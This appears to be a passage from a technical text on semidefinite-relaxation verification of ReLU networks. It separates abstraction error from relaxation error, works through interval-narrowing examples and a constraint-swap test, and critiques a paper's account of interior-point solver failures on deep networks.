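$$\begin{aligned}\tfrac34-\big(y-\tfrac34x\big)&=\tfrac34(-x)(x+1)+y(x-y)+\big(y-\tfrac{x+1}2\big)^2+\tfrac12(x+1)^2,\\ \tfrac34-\big(y-\tfrac34x\big)&=\tfrac1{12}x(3-x)+\tfrac13\,y(x-y)+\tfrac1{12}(2y-x-3)^2 .\end{aligned}$$

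Hence $p_Q=p^*=0.75$, the abstraction error is 0 and the relaxation error is 0.125.

The relaxation error can be zero even when the solver's matrix has rank above one. If the family also contains the chord $y\le\tfrac34(x+1)$, the bound is exactly 0.75, and both $(-1,0)$ and $(3,3)$ attain it, so every mixture of the two is also optimal. An interior-point solver, which moves through matrices with only positive eigenvalues, tends towards an optimal matrix of the highest rank, which here is three. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations* notes that such a solver finds a rank-one solution when that solution is unique.

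Adding a small term to the output quantity can break the tie. Maximising $y-3x/4+0.001x$ leaves $(3,3)$ as the only optimal point, so the new matrix has rank one. The original output quantity equals 0.75 at that point. This matches the original bound, so the relaxation was exact.

### Narrowing the intervals

Both errors are positive for the same neuron when the output quantity is $x/4-y$ and the family contains only the box and the sector. The table shows how the procedure narrows the two intervals.

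| Step | Result | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the program and run the network at the recovered input 0.5 | $d_Q=0.875$, $p^*\ge-0.375$ | 0 to 1.25 | 0 to 1.25 |
| Search the described set from $(0.5,0)$ | $p_Q\ge0.75$ at $(3,0)$ | 0 to 1.25 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Search the network's inputs from 0.5 | $p^*\ge0$ at $x=0$ | 0 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Split at 0 and keep the sector | $p_Q\le0.75$ | 0 to 0.75 | 0.125 |
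| Split at 0 and use the exact line on each half | $p^*\le0$ | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The last two rows use the same split but bound different quantities. Keeping the original constraints on every piece gives upper bounds on $p_Q$. Fitting new constraints to each piece tightens the description and gives upper bounds on $p^*$. A branching verifier normally refits its constraints to verify the network, so using its result as an estimate of $p_Q$ would count abstraction error as relaxation error.

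A local search for $p_Q$ may choose any $y$ that the constraints allow, while an attack on the network must compute $y$ from $x$. An attack therefore also gives a lower limit on $p_Q$, but a weak one when the constraints describe the network loosely.

For Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks, *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses mixed-integer quadratic programming to bound $p^*$ from below and above. As the method's tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks, its value rises towards a lower bound on the constant, and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives an upper bound. The two bounds agree for almost all weights and biases. They differ for the identity network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ because both neuron inputs are zero at $x=0$, so the upper bound includes the pattern with both neurons active and equals 2.

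### The swap test

Solving again with a different QC family gives information about both errors without a global solver. If adding a redundant constraint lowers the bound, the relaxation error was at least as large as the decrease, because $p_Q$ has not changed. For $x/4-y$, adding the redundant constraint $y\ge(x-3)/4$ lowers the bound from 0.875 to 0.75, so the relaxation error was at least 0.125.

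Measuring abstraction error requires a constraint that shrinks the described set and a known point of the old set. Let $v$ be the output quantity at that point, and let $d'$ be the bound from the new, valid family. Then $p_Q\ge v$ for the old family and $p^*\le d'$, so the old abstraction error is at least $v-d'$. In the example, adding $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ lowers the bound to 0. The old set contained $(3,0)$, where $x/4-y=0.75$, so the abstraction error is at least 0.75. This limit and the lower limit on relaxation error add up to 0.875. The total gap is also 0.875, since the certified bound is 0.875 and the network attains 0 at $x=0$, so both limits are exact.

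The bound can drop when the described set shrinks, even without abstraction error. For $y-3x/4$ with the box and sector, the abstraction error is already zero. Adding the products $y(3-x)\ge0$ and $(y-x)(x+1)\ge0$ shrinks the described set and lowers the bound from 0.875 to 0.75, but this whole improvement is relaxation error. The test therefore compares $d'$ with a value that the old set attains, here at most 0.75, rather than with the old bound.

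If the bound does not change, the test is inconclusive, because a new constraint can have no effect even when both errors are positive.

### When the solver fails

A solver's result may differ from $d_Q$, which adds a third term, solver error, to the measured gap. Solver error can have either sign and is easy to mistake for relaxation error.

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* reports that solvers fail on deep networks. Interior-point solvers work best when the lifted program is strictly feasible, meaning that some matrix with only positive eigenvalues satisfies all the constraints. To test for strict feasibility, the paper maximizes the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible matrices. The program is strictly feasible if and only if this maximum is positive.

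The test used ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on 5-by-5-pixel images, and 512-bit arithmetic. A separate experiment solved the verification programs themselves for full-size digit images in ordinary precision, with 50 problems at each depth. A solve counted as successful if the values of the lifted program and the weight program agreed to within $10^{-6}$.

| Layers | Largest smallest eigenvalue, small digit images | Solved: Raghunathan and colleagues' program | Solved: with chords added | Solved: ReLU equation loosened | Solved: neuron bounds removed |
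|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | $-4.1\times10^{-10}$ | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | $-8.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | test did not finish | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

A negative value in the second column must be numerical error, because the product table of any real signal is feasible and has no negative eigenvalues. The test finished in only 18% of cases at ten layers and 2% at twelve. The measurements therefore show that the set of feasible matrices becomes extremely thin with depth, but not that its interior disappears. At any depth, an average of the product tables of real signals is strictly feasible if every neuron is active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, and no fixed weighted sum of the inputs, the neuron outputs and 1 is zero throughout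 the box.

A neuron that the program knows to be inactive does destroy the interior. Its output bounds are both zero, so its constraint is $-y^2\ge0$, which forces a zero onto the diagonal of $Z$. Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ in $[-2,0]$. The lifted program then gives $y\le0$, but the weight program can only approach this value:

$$\frac1{4\lambda}-y=\lambda(-y^2)+\lambda\Big(y-\frac1{2\lambda}\Big)^2 .$$

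A larger weight $\lambda$ gives a better bound, but no finite weights prove $y\le0$ itself. The two programs still have the same optimal value, but a solver can only approach it by letting the weights grow without limit. The bound is also sensitive to small violations. If the solver lets $y^2$ reach $10^{-6}$, the bound rises from 0 to about $10^{-3}$.

The paper deletes neurons that α-CROWN identifies as inactive, and argues that the inactive neurons it misses still leave the feasible set with no interior. This argument fails because a missed neuron enters the program with a positive upper bound, which does not force its diagonal entry to zero. For the neuron on $[-2,0]$, dropping the constraint $-y^2\ge0$ restores strict feasibility and raises the bound from 0 to $\tfrac14$.

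A second argument bounds the smallest eigenvalue from above by the size of each neuron's weights, so a single neuron with tiny weights makes the interior thin. Rescaling should therefore help, but it barely did in the experiments.

The evidence from published benchmark networks is also weak. The paper tested one problem on each of four networks with 100 neurons per layer. Two of the three two-layer networks gave $1.1\times10^{-4}$ and $5.3\times10^{-5}$, both above the $2.1\times10^{-5}$ average for the small two-layer networks, which caused no trouble. The third two-layer network gave $-1.3\times10^{-5}$ and a nine-layer network gave $-1.8\times10^{-4}$, so the solver's error was at least that large in each case and the sign of the true value is unknown.

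The paper proposes five remedies, which affect the two errors differently:

- Loosening the ReLU equation to $-0.01\le y(y-t)\le0.01$ enlarges the described set. A neuron with input 0 may then return up to $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, and this is abstraction error. The paper finds a relatively large loss in the bounds.
- Allowing outputs between $0.01t$ and 0 for negative inputs $t$ also enlarges the described set, but only slightly. It solved no more problems than the program with chords at eight layers, and 4% at ten.
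- Removing the bounds on hidden neurons, which are redundant here, can add only relaxation error.
- Rescaling the matrix, or rescaling the weights of each layer, changes neither error in exact arithmetic. Each method solved 88% of the problems at eight layers and 8% at ten.

Removing the neuron bounds was by far the most effective remedy. The program of Raghunathan and colleagues failed on 144 of 350 problems, and removing the bounds solved 127 of them. This remedy alone matches the paper's main result, that its methods solve 88% of the problems that existing programs could not. But the loss of strict feasibility may not be the whole explanation. On the small images, even with the bounds removed, the eigenvalue test gave $-4.1\times10^{-10}$ for twelve layers, a depth at which the solver succeeded on every full-size problem.

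The paper calls the neuron bounds unhelpful because removing them barely changed the certified values. That comparison includes only problems that every method solved, so it covers at most one ten-layer problem and none with more layers. The neuron on $[-2,0]$ shows that a bound can matter a great deal, and Khalife and colleagues obtained much narrower output intervals by tightening such bounds on aircraft-control networks. A cautious approach is to solve the program both with and without the neuron bounds. If both runs succeed, the difference between their values is the relaxation error that the bounds remove. If only the run without the bounds succeeds, its value is still an upper limit on $d_Q$ for the full family.

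The choice of solver also matters. The paper used SDPA, with a high-precision version for the eigenvalue test, instead of the commercial solver MOSEK. Its MOSEK solutions violated equations by about $10^{-6}$, and MOSEK's settings can permit slightly negative eigenvalues. Another standard remedy, facial reduction, replaces the program with an equivalent one that has smaller matrices and an interior. For a neuron known to be inactive, this means deleting the neuron. In general, facial reduction requires solving more semidefinite programs, which can also be unstable, and the paper did not test it.

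These failures change the first step of the procedure. After the eigenvalue correction that Chiu and Zhang use, the solver's weights give a valid upper limit on $d_Q$. A moment matrix that satisfies the constraints exactly gives a lower limit. The relaxation error then lies between the lower limit minus $B$ and the upper limit minus $A$, where $[A,B]$ is the bracket for $p_Q$. If the solver does not converge and its weights cannot be repaired, $d_Q$ remains unmeasured, and the failure is not evidence of a large relaxation error.
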